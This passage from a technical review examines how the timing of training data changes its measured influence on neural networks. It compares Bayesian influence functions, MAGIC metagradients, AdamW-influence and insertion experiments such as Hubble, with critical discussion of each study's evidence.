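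The toy experiment uses a dataset that Saxe and colleagues designed in 2019 to study how networks acquire categories. The dataset contains eight living things, four animals and four plants. The animals divide into mammals and birds, and the mammals into dog and cat. The network receives only an object's identity and must output its 15 features. It has two linear layers with 50 hidden units between them, starts from very small random weights, and trains for 10,000 epochs. Networks like this learn the broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

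Lee and colleagues tracked how the dog influenced the network's learning of other objects over the course of training. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, giving the dog more weight helped it learn the sparrow but hindered it in learning the pine. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, giving the dog more weight hindered it in learning the sparrow. The dog's influence on the cat and on the penguin was about the same early in training and differed later. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of two groups began to diverge.

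The ghost dot-product's rule for linear layers, (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂), explains the reversal without any Bayesian theory. The dog and the sparrow share no input, so their product in the first layer is zero. In the second layer, a is the object's internal representation and b is its error. At first the network's outputs for both animals lack the features that animals share, so their errors agree and a step that improves one output improves the other. Once the network has learned those features, the two representations are still similar, but the dog's output needs more mammal features and fewer bird features, while the sparrow's needs the reverse. A step that corrects the dog's output now makes the sparrow's worse. Immediate credit would therefore change sign, and adding up the dog's credit over training could hide both effects.

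Lee and colleagues checked the BIF against two other methods. They derived the influence analytically, which is possible because the learning curves of linear networks have exact formulas. They also retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses on the other objects at every epoch. All three methods gave similar curves, with the same kind of reversals.

The BIF agrees with retraining partly because of how the sampler's settings were chosen. The paper tests a wide range of step sizes, pull strengths and temperatures (the temperature controls how strongly the samples favour low losses), and shows the combination whose curves correlated best with the retraining results. But the correlation changed smoothly with the settings, so the match doesn't depend on one lucky combination. The analytical curves and a damped influence function, neither of which uses the sampler, also show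 the pattern.

Retraining without the dog also measures something slightly different from the BIF. At epoch 5,000, for example, comparing the retrained network with the original gives the accumulated effect of every use of the dog so far, while the BIF gives the sensitivity at that moment. The experiment that left the dog out for only 100 epochs at a time is a closer match. Leaving it out affected the loss for the cat most near epochs 3,000 and 6,000, where the BIF also peaked. This is good evidence that the BIF can find the periods when one object's learning depends most on another.

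The effects may be temporary, though, because the network is large enough to fit all eight objects exactly. With enough training, it would learn the sparrow with or without the dog. In this experiment, an example mostly helps or harms by changing how fast the network learns.

### Brackets and repeated text in a language model

Lee and colleagues measured the BIF between individual tokens in the 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. They used 600 short passages and sorted many of the tokens into classes by their role in structuring text, such as word endings, formatting, and left and right delimiters (opening and closing brackets and quotation marks). They averaged the influence between classes at each checkpoint, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

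Very early in training, left and right delimiters helped each other, but they soon began to harm each other, increasingly so as the model learned to tell them apart. As with the dog and the sparrow, two groups seem to help each other while the model is learning what they share and to harm each other once it has to separate them. The pattern is less consistent within individual bracket types. Opening and closing brackets came to help each other later in training for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses.

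Another class consisted of tokens that complete a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model can predict B from what followed A the first time. Researchers have traced this ability to induction heads, components that find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. The mutual help between tokens of this class began to grow after about 1,000 steps and to decline after roughly 30,000 more. Earlier research on Pythia had found a similar rise and fall in the induction mechanism itself.

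The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the beginning of this rise, so Lee and colleagues trained another 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so only the repetition could link them. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while the influence between the unrepeated halves stayed low. A standard score for induction heads began to rise just before the influence did. The rise in the BIF therefore seems to reflect the mechanism forming, but in this run it did not come early enough to predict it.

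The results for Pythia are descriptive, since no retraining experiment checked the influence of one token class on another. Lee and colleagues chose the sampler's settings by how well a token's strongest influences predicted its class, although they found similar overall patterns with the other settings they tried. The BIF also did poorly when Kreer and colleagues tested it on this model, the 14-million-parameter Pythia. They fine-tuned the model on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts and obtained an LDS of 0.11 for the BIF, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for simple gradient dot products. The 0.11 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. The BIF had done about as well as EK-FAC on an image classifier, and they attribute its weaker result on Pythia to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

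### Giving the same data more weight at different times

The most direct way to test the effect of timing in a language model is to intervene during training. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on repeated-pattern tokens by four during one 500-step window. In separate runs, the window started at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. A control run had no extra weighting, and all runs had the same initial parameters and data order.

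In the control run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. In the window starting at step 2,000, it made little difference to the timing, but the induction score stayed high for longer after its peak. Extra weight in later windows made the heads form sooner, at about step 5,000 in the earliest case. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the score rose sharply during the window.

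So the same kind of data, given the same extra weight for the same number of steps, had opposite effects at different times. Because the runs were otherwise identical, the extra weight must have caused the differences. But the runs all share one starting point, so they don't show how much the timing of induction heads varies by chance. The test also covers a whole class of tokens, so it gives little evidence about any single text.

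It is less clear that the BIF was needed to predict the result. Lee and colleagues expected extra weight to help most when the BIF between repeated-pattern tokens was strongly negative, but they also explain the results by how quickly it was falling. In the control run the BIF fell slowly for 2,000 steps and then quickly, so ranking the windows by its level or by its rate of change gives much the same order. A simpler rule, that extra practice helps more when the model is close to acquiring the skill anyway, also gives much the same order. Six windows are too few to tell these explanations apart.

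Wang and Murfet found that giving more weight to tokens associated with the induction mechanism made it form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The speedup seems to conflict with the harm from early windows. They also used a 3-million-parameter model, but they changed the token weights once, before training began, so the change covered both the start of training and the later, receptive period. The two results are compatible if the extra weight helped more in the later period than it hurt at the start. Wang and Murfet also selected their tokens by a different method, which could account for some of the difference.

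Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to find the training texts that contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the period when these heads form. Removing up to 10% of the texts, chosen by their influence scores, delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating random texts had almost no effect. In every case the heads eventually reached similar scores, so here too the data mainly affected the speed of learning. The most influential texts were spread evenly over the training steps, but this is weak evidence about whether timing matters, because influence functions don't account for when the model was trained on a text.

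### From an ideal Bayesian learner to SGD

The phase-transition argument is about a Bayesian learner, which updates a distribution over parameters as data arrives, whereas SGD keeps only one set of parameters. Lee and colleagues call the link between Bayesian learning and SGD their main theoretical gap, and Wang and Murfet describe it as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares the two kinds of transition in a very small network. In one version of the network, every known transition during training lowered the loss and raised the learning coefficient, as the theory predicts. Each of these would imply a matching Bayesian transition if the formula's constant terms could be ignored. Those terms matter less for transitions at large n, so the evidence is stronger there.

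There is a further mismatch in how Lee and colleagues measure influence. The between-phase term arises because the distribution covers both regions at once, but the sampler stays close to a single checkpoint. If U and V are far apart, the samples will all come from one of them and the between-phase term will be missing. A measured peak could then reflect a real transition in training, but the formula would not explain it. For the toy network, the changing errors of the dog and the sparrow are enough to explain the reversal.

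The sampler may not even represent its own neighbourhood correctly. *From Global to Local* (2025) explains that samplers of this type are not guaranteed to converge to the right distribution in neural networks, and tests them on deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients are known exactly. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of check to narrow down the settings for their toy model, but Pythia has no exact values to compare against.

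The settings can affect the sign as well as the size of an influence. Kreer and colleagues found that, at the same checkpoint, the BIF and EK-FAC gave opposite signs for the influence of photographs of oranges on a photograph of a lemon. They suspect both are right at different scales, with oranges helping a model to recognise fruit in general but making it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. If so, whether one example helps another depends on how far the sampler moves from the checkpoint, as well as on the stage of training.

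## Do these scores predict what happens when the model is retrained?

The most direct way to check an attribution method is to remove some data, retrain, and compare the result with the prediction. Removing one example rarely changes the loss much, so researchers usually retrain without each of many random subsets and report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. The predicted change for a subset is the sum of the removed examples' scores. An LDS of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and guessing would give about 0.

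Ilyas and Engstrom keep the initial parameters and the order of the data fixed when they retrain, so only the missing data can change the result. Bae and colleagues instead average over several random seeds when they test SOURCE. When the seeds vary, they cause part of the difference between two models, and no attribution method could predict that part.

Chen and colleagues show in their work on sketching that if the effects of the removed examples add up, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual changes equals the correlation between the estimated and true scores. The LDS therefore checks scores across the whole dataset. Like the tests of SOURCE, however, it checks only each example's total score, not how that total is divided among the example's uses in training.

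### Near-perfect results on short runs

MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run, had an LDS close to 1 in all three settings that Ilyas and Engstrom tried in April 2025. In the first, they trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures for 600 steps (12 epochs in batches of 1,000). When they removed 1% of the pictures at a time, the LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. In the second, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on around 300,000 instruction-following examples, training only a small add-on. The LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. In the third, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia.

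MAGIC predicted the approximate size of the losses as well as their order. Its predictions became less accurate as more of the data was removed, up to 20%, as one would expect from a method that extrapolates in a straight line.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with its own open-source implementation and 400 retrained models. The LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE and 0.26 for the EK-FAC influence function. Part of MAGIC's lead over SOURCE may be because SOURCE estimates an average over batch orders, while MAGIC follows one run.

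Quirke and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, again training only an add-on, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This tests only the highest scores, but on a model too large to retrain hundreds of times.

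All of these runs are short compared with pretraining. The GPT-2 replication took about 290 steps and the 7-billion-parameter run about 1,000. The language models were already pretrained when attribution began. The image classifier was trained from scratch, but it used a wide network and a scaled-down final output, two of the changes that make metagradients better behaved.

### A full run from scratch

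*MathaMAGICal* (Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic of four types: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal explanations, and code traces, which are short programs showing the same calculations. The training data included multiplication followed by addition but never addition followed by multiplication, and the test was 200 problems of the second kind. MAGIC gave one score to each block of 512 tokens.

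The first attempt was to score every block in the full 30,518-step training run of a model with 86 million parameters. D, the derivative that MAGIC carries backwards through training, grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run, but ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. The overflow affects the earliest blocks because the calculation runs backwards.

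Lee and colleagues then repeated the calculation with a limit on the size of D. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another. They used 12 subsets per seed, which is too few to distinguish these values from zero. Each time the limit applies, it also distorts the scores by shrinking the credit of all earlier steps relative to later ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the clipping and how much from the length of the run. Stronger damping in the optimizer didn't help, because the model then learned no arithmetic.

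### Windows of 25 to 400 steps

Shorter stretches worked much better. For each of four 100-step windows, which started from checkpoints of their 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues retrained 48 times with a random 1% of the blocks missing and computed the LDS for eight test problems:

| Checkpoint | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
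| Step 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| Step 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Step 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These windows are continuations of training rather than pieces of the original run. They used batches of 512 blocks instead of 64, with a constant learning rate, and went through their data twice. The results show that MAGIC can predict the effects of removing training data within such a continuation, but not that it can recover what the original run's steps contributed.

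The dot product of the training and test gradients at the starting checkpoint predicted the results of retraining much less well than MAGIC. It scored 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the larger model's windows and between −0.08 and 0.10 on four of the smaller model's, while MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the same subsets. This is weak evidence against immediate credits in general, because they use the gradients at each step rather than only at the start.

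For the 86-million-parameter model, they also varied the length of the window and the batch size:

| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.90–0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

The longest window was no better than guessing. But Lee and colleagues don't single out length as the cause, because batch size and the number of steps varied together across the experiments. On a fixed amount of data, smaller batches mean more steps, and windows with 64 blocks per step scored only 0.08. Lee and colleagues never ran the smaller model for 100 steps with 512 blocks each, which would have helped separate the two factors. The larger model did well with that combination, so batch size may matter a good deal, although the two models also differed in other ways.

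### Rankings that apply to only one run

Scores that predict retraining almost perfectly in one run can be useless for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Scores from different random seeds agreed no better, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The scores can still be correct for each run, because MAGIC estimates a block's effect in a particular run.

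Patterns by type of data did carry over, which matters when choosing what to credit. Worked examples and isolated facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the 5% most helpful blocks as in the data overall, and they were overrepresented to a similar degree among the 5% most harmful. Web text had less than a quarter of its expected share of either group until the model had largely learned the skill.

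Since these helpful and harmful blocks largely cancel out, the average score for each type was close to zero. One might conclude that the model could do without worked examples. To find out, Lee and colleagues returned to the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight epochs:

| Blocks deleted | Test problems solved (mean of three seeds) |
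|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal explanations | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |

Deleting a whole type measures something different from the scores. When a random 1% of blocks is missing, plenty of worked examples remain, so each score reflects the effect of having slightly more or less of one block. Deleting all the worked examples removes the only data written in the format of the test. It also removes 12.5% of the blocks at once, for eight epochs instead of two, so extrapolating linearly from the scores is much less likely to work.

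The four arithmetic types did rank in the same order by how much deletion hurt the model as by their overrepresentation among the most helpful blocks. With only four types, this would happen by chance one time in 24. The improvement from deleting web text is harder to interpret, because the deletion removed only a quarter of that text and also raised the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 57%.

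### Testing the score of a single use

Deng and colleagues (May 2026) tested scores for example-time pairs directly, by comparing unrolled estimates with actual single-use removal effects. They divide the error into three parts:

- **Configuration:** the formula doesn't match how the model was trained, usually because it assumes SGD when the developer used AdamW.
- **Algorithm:** the method approximates the effect of skipping a use, for example by treating it as a very small change.
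- **System:** rounding and hardware randomness make even two identical runs differ slightly.

Their method, AdamW-influence, addresses the first part. Skipping a use changes the batch gradient, which changes AdamW's two running averages as well as the parameters. The method therefore follows three changes through training: dθ in the parameters, dm in the average gradient m, and dv in the average squared gradient v. With g for the batch gradient, H for the batch Hessian, h for H·dθ, s for √v + ε, and κ for weight decay, each later step updates them as follows:

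dm ← β₁·dm + (1 − β₁)·h

dv ← β₂·dv + 2(1 − β₂)·g·h

dθ ← (1 − ηκ)·dθ − η·[dm/s − m·dv/(2√v·s²)]

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, and vectors are multiplied and divided entry by entry. These formulas leave out Adam's correction for having few gradients early in training. The method takes about three times as much computation as the SGD version.

The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual single-use removal effects for models trained with AdamW:

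| Model | Steps | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 78 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 78 | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 96 | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 | 96 | 0.00001 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 64 | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
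| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 64 | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the formula that matches the optimizer helps in every case. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifier with SGD instead, the SGD formula did better, so AdamW-influence isn't always the better method. AdamW-influence's correlations are also still low at the higher learning rates, even though none of these runs reached 100 steps. With GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of steps halved the correlation.

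For the digit classifier, most of the remaining error came from estimating how the parameters change, and little came from converting that change into a change in test loss. Deng and colleagues attribute the error to treating the skipped use as a very small change, but AdamW-influence also replaces the true Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation. For everything except the digit classifier, it also tracks only a random selection of the parameters. These shortcuts probably matter, because MAGIC uses neither and reached an LDS of 0.98 on GPT-2 over a longer run. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because MAGIC's is for groups of whole examples and AdamW-influence's is for single uses. Deng and colleagues leave the analysis of MAGIC's errors to future work.

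### Why the error grows with the number of later steps

The reason is easiest to see for SGD with exact Hessians. Let δₖ be the actual change in the parameters at step k from skipping an earlier use, and let Gₖ(θ) be the gradient of batch k at parameters θ. Subtracting the original update from the altered one gives:

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ − ηₖ · [Gₖ(θₖ + δₖ) − Gₖ(θₖ)] ≈ Pₖδₖ − (ηₖ/2) · Tₖ[δₖ, δₖ]

Pₖ is I − ηₖHₖ, as before. Tₖ contains the third derivatives of the batch loss, which describe how the curvature itself changes as the parameters move. Unrolling keeps only Pₖδₖ. The error at the end of training is therefore approximately:

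−½ · Σ P_(T−1) ⋯ Pₖ₊₁ · ηₖTₖ[δₖ, δₖ], where the sum runs over the later steps k

Every later step adds its own error, which is proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the change at that step. The remaining matrices then multiply this error and enlarge it in directions of negative curvature. If a change grows by 0.45% per step, it is about 90 times as large after 1,000 steps, and the error added at that step is about 8,000 times as large.

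A different one-parameter example shows how badly an exact derivative can mislead. Suppose the rest of training uses the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has two equally good minima at −1 and 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. An early use of an example leaves w at 0.01, and without that use w would be −0.01. The table shows how far apart the two runs are after different numbers of later steps:

| Later steps | Estimated difference in w | Actual difference in w |
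|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 2.00 |

The estimate is good for 30 steps. By 100 steps, the original run has settled at 1, where a very small early change makes almost no difference, so the derivative is almost zero. But skipping the use sends w to −1, so the exact derivative gives almost no credit to a use that decided which minimum the run reached.

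Deng and colleagues derive a similar error formula for AdamW and use it to estimate, without retraining, which scores are least reliable. In tests on digit classifiers, the estimated and actual error sizes had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89.

Their other remedy is to look less far ahead. When choosing training data, they score each candidate by its estimated effect K steps later, so K = 0 means immediate credit. The best K for a digit classifier was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. For Llama 3.2, selecting data during training with K = 2 gave a perplexity of 1.89 on one task, compared with 1.96 when they used scores from a complete earlier run. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. A short horizon is sensible for selecting data, but it doesn't measure what an early use of an example contributed to the finished model.

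### When tiny changes send a run elsewhere

Real training runs can also be very sensitive to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same batches, with all other randomness fixed, and slightly altered one of each pair. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two reach different solutions. The researchers measured this by the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises on a straight line between the two sets of parameters. The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training.

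*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar early period. In one image classifier, a change of size 0.0000001 before about step 2,500 led to a high loss barrier and different predictions on test images. Later changes had far less effect.

In language models, the sensitive period can come after the beginning of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps and made changes of size 0.00001 at different checkpoints. After a change at step 2,000 and 1,000 more steps on the same batches, the altered model's top next-token prediction differed from the original's about 27% of the time. After a change at step 4,000, the figure was 1% to 1.5%. With two other random seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints they selected were at steps 1,500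 and 3,500. The learning rate at a checkpoint correlated at 0.98 with how far the subsequent updates diverged, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates make attribution less accurate.

Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches, wider networks and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start made training more stable. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. These findings may help explain why MAGIC has done best on fine-tuning, wide networks and large batches.

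They also found that the distance between the two runs did not grow exponentially, although a linear approximation would predict that it does. So an exponentially growing derivative, like the one in *MathaMAGICal*, can't describe the effect of a real change for long.

This creates a problem for scores given to early uses of an example, and better derivatives cannot solve it. Skipping one example at one step slightly changes the parameters. In a sensitive period, skipping almost any example could lead to a different model, so a large removal effect may be weak evidence of what the model learned from that example. One could check by comparing the effect with that of random parameter changes of the same size. Repeating a run also becomes a less reliable test. Deng and colleagues found that rounding and hardware randomness caused little error in their short runs, but over a long run they might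 change the outcome.

Average loss also changes, though less than individual predictions do. When Liu and colleagues made similar changes to a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, 2.3% of its top predictions were different after 200 steps, while the average loss moved by only 0.0006. Even that shift is large compared with the effects that attribution tries to measure. In the first of the four 152-million-parameter windows, removing 1% of the data typically changed the test loss by about 0.0003, although the models and tests differ too much for more than a rough comparison.

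## How much does the same data's effect differ between early and late training?

Researchers study the effect of timing in two ways. Some score the same examples at several points in training, which shows directly how timing changes their effects. Others compare examples that happened to come early with different examples that happened to come late. Developers usually shuffle their data, so early and late texts from the same source should be similar on average. If their average scores still differ, timing is the likely cause, although this comparison can't show how a particular text would have scored at another time.

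### The same examples in different stages

Xu and Wu split training into early, middle and late stages and used their tracker to score the same examples in each. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 0.15 means 57.5% of pairs keep their order, and a tau of 0.78 means 89% do.

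The models were a logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers of eight units. Every task had two classes, such as telling 1s from 7s. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which Xu and Wu looked for trends in each example's influence:

| Task | Model | Tau between early and late stages | Examples classed as "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Logistic regression | 0.62 | 65% |
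| Census records | Small network | 0.41 | 98% |
| Newsgroup posts | Logistic regression | 0.78 | 86% |
| Newsgroup posts | Small network | 0.57 | 79% |
| Handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 0.15 | 80% |
| Handwritten digits | Small network | 0.18 | 67% |
| Handwritten letters | Logistic regression | 0.40 | 75% |
| Handwritten letters | Small network | 0.40 | 78% |

Xu and Wu describe the correlations between early and late stages as consistently low. This fits the results on the digits, where the small network's tau also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21. But the correlation was not low for logistic regression on the newsgroup posts, where nearly nine in ten pairs kept their order.

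The high shares of stable examples can coexist with the low correlations because "stable" is defined loosely here. For each of 256 examples, Xu and Wu repeated each of 20 epochs without that example and recorded the change in loss. They standardised the changes within each epoch, since all effects shrink as a model converges, and fitted a straight line to each example's 20 values. An example with a significant downward trend is an early influencer, and one with a significant upward trend is a late bloomer. Most of the others count as stable unless their values fluctuate a lot.

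An example therefore counts as stable as long as it has no clear linear trend. Suppose half of the variation in each stage's scores comes from lasting differences between examples, and half from noise that is independent across stages. No example then has a real trend, but if the scores are normally distributed, the tau between any two stages is only 0.33. Tau also counts every pair of examples equally, including pairs with almost no influence, whose order can easily change.

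Unlike the one-epoch test, the tracker's score for a stage also includes how the stage's updates changed the effects of the example's earlier uses. Suppose an example's late uses have no effect and late training halves the effect of its early uses. Its late score would then be minus half its early score. If this held for every example, the early and late rankings would be exact opposites. Some of the low correlations may therefore reflect early effects fading rather than late uses having new effects.

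The stage scores also add up to the score for the whole of training. The middle stage's rankings agreed well with the full-training rankings, with a tau of 0.72 to 0.89. Xu and Wu suggest that scoring the middle of training may be enough to find influential examples, but the rankings agree partly because the full-training score includes the middle stage's score.

In another test, they gave 51 digits the wrong label and tried to find them using scores from a single epoch. With a convolutional network, they found an average of 41.5 using first-epoch scores and 48.7 using last-epoch scores. With logistic regression, they found more using first-epoch scores, 47.9 compared with 42.9. Whether mislabeled examples are easier to find early or late in training seems to depend on the model.

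### Inserting the same data at different points

Researchers who control the training data can train several language models, give each the same text at a different stage, and test the finished models. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They collected book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, and removed matching documents from the ordinary training data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. One model received the texts throughout training, and six others each received them during only one half or one quarter of the run.

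The final model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. The tests included the model's loss on a passage, its choice between a text and a paraphrase, and its ability to complete a biography.

Intermediate checkpoints show that a model can learn the inserted texts and then forget them once they stop appearing. So early texts can have a large effect at the time, and they differ from late ones mainly in how much of that effect survives. Similar texts later in training probably don't explain the loss, because Wei and colleagues had removed matching documents. The loss looks more like ordinary forgetting than like later texts taking over an earlier one's influence.

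The comparison between the first and last quarters is fair, since both models received the same texts at the same density. The comparison with the evenly spread texts is less fair, because a text repeated 16 times within one quarter appears four times as often during that quarter. The design also can't separate the effect of seeing a text early from the effect of seeing it long before the test, since at least 75 billion tokens of other data followed the first-quarter texts. The tests measure recall, so a text the model can no longer reproduce may still have affected its general abilities.

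Sam, Goyal and colleagues looked at behaviour instead in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with data free of harmful content. They introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training: harmful texts rewritten to explain the risks, examples of refusing dangerous requests, and harmful texts marked with a special tag. A fourth model received no safety data.

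Sam and colleagues found that the best starting point depended on how they used the model. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the safest models. After further training on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, starting at around 20% worked best. But starting at 0% worked best with a decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. They suggest that this method needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, which a model can build up over the whole of pretraining.

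However, the models that started earlier also trained on more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the new mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60% trained on it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing itself matters because more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. That isn't conclusive, because an intermediate amount of safety data could be best regardless of timing. The same problem affects their general knowledge results, where the model that started at 0% answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly and the one that started at 60% answered 5.8%.

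Giving every model the same amount of the data, but in different training windows, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. *Hubble* takes this approach, as do Lee and colleagues in their test of extra weight on repeated-pattern tokens.

### From general to specialised text

Most evidence from pretraining compares different texts. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, books, code and other text. They used In-Run Data Shapley to calculate how much each source contributed to predicting a mathematical text. Over the first 10,000 steps, scientific preprints received far more credit than their share of the data would suggest. The credit for general web pages was positive in the first few steps, then negative, then close to zero.

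Wang, Mittal and colleagues think that general text helps at first because it teaches grammar and common knowledge, and that text closer to the test becomes more important once the model has learned those basics. This is plausible, but even the later stage here is very early in training. Each step used 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, so 10,000 steps cover about 164 million tokens, and the run was set to stop at 500,000 steps. The test text was also mathematical, and web pages might remain useful if the test text resembled them.

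The average credit per text shrank towards zero as training went on. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that later texts contribute less to improving the model. This is true of the improvement at each step, since the loss drops fastest at the start, but it doesn't show that late texts matter less to the finished model.

### Three phases in a short run

Data value embedding estimates what remains at the end, and it gives a different picture. Wang and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1% of the Pile and estimated each text's effect on the final model's loss on unseen text. They averaged the scores over each batch and divided them by the learning rate. The results fell into three phases:

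- **A brief early phase of high influence**, during roughly the first 2,000 steps.
- **A long phase of low influence**, through the early and middle part of the run.
- **A gradual rise**, in which later batches had more influence than earlier ones.

They explain this by the size of the gradients and the number of updates that follow. Gradients are very large at the start, so early texts keep a lot of influence even after losing most of what they had. Gradients then become smaller and change more slowly, and batches differ mainly in how much subsequent training acts on them. Suppose an early gradient has size 10 and 5% of its effect survives, a middle one has size 1 and 20% survives, and a late one has size 1 and 90% survives. The remaining effects are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the same pattern of a fall followed by a rise.

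The method partly causes the late rise, because it can show later updates shrinking an effect but not enlarging it, so later batches tend to score higher if gradients stay about the same size. The rise did not appear when Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 model on the Pile. It did appear when they trained the same model for three epochs on a much smaller set of Wikipedia articles, probably because the model began to overfit.

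Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and tested it on a passage from the training data about a military video game. After the first epoch, the most influential training text was an article about war history. After the second and third epochs, it was the test passage itself. They suggest that the model first trained on the passage during the low-influence phase, so little of that effect remained.

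To test whether they could use the phases to save computation, they selected training data only at certain times. At each selection step, they drew twice as many texts as they needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched those of a small held-out batch. Skipping selection between steps 2,000 and 20,000 preserved 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps gave about half.

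The length of the late period is unclear, though. Wang and colleagues report that selecting in the early and late periods reduced the extra computation more than fivefold. If every selection step takes the same amount of computation, the run must have ended before step 22,500. But they also put the early phase at less than 4% of training, and 2,000 steps would be about 9% or more of such a run.

### Progress towards the final parameters

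These results depend on the choice of test data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) avoids that choice by measuring how far each text moved the model towards its final parameters, θ_T. Let Sₜ be the squared distance between θₜ and θ_T. A batch's contribution is Sₜ − Sₜ₊₁, which is how much its update reduced that squared distance.

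To divide the contribution among the batch's examples, Nishida and colleagues assume SGD. Write Δ(z, t) for −αₜ∇ℓ(z, θₜ), which is z's part of the update. Their formula then simplifies to:

contribution of z at step t = 2 · Δ(z, t) · [θ_T − (θₜ + θₜ₊₁)/2]

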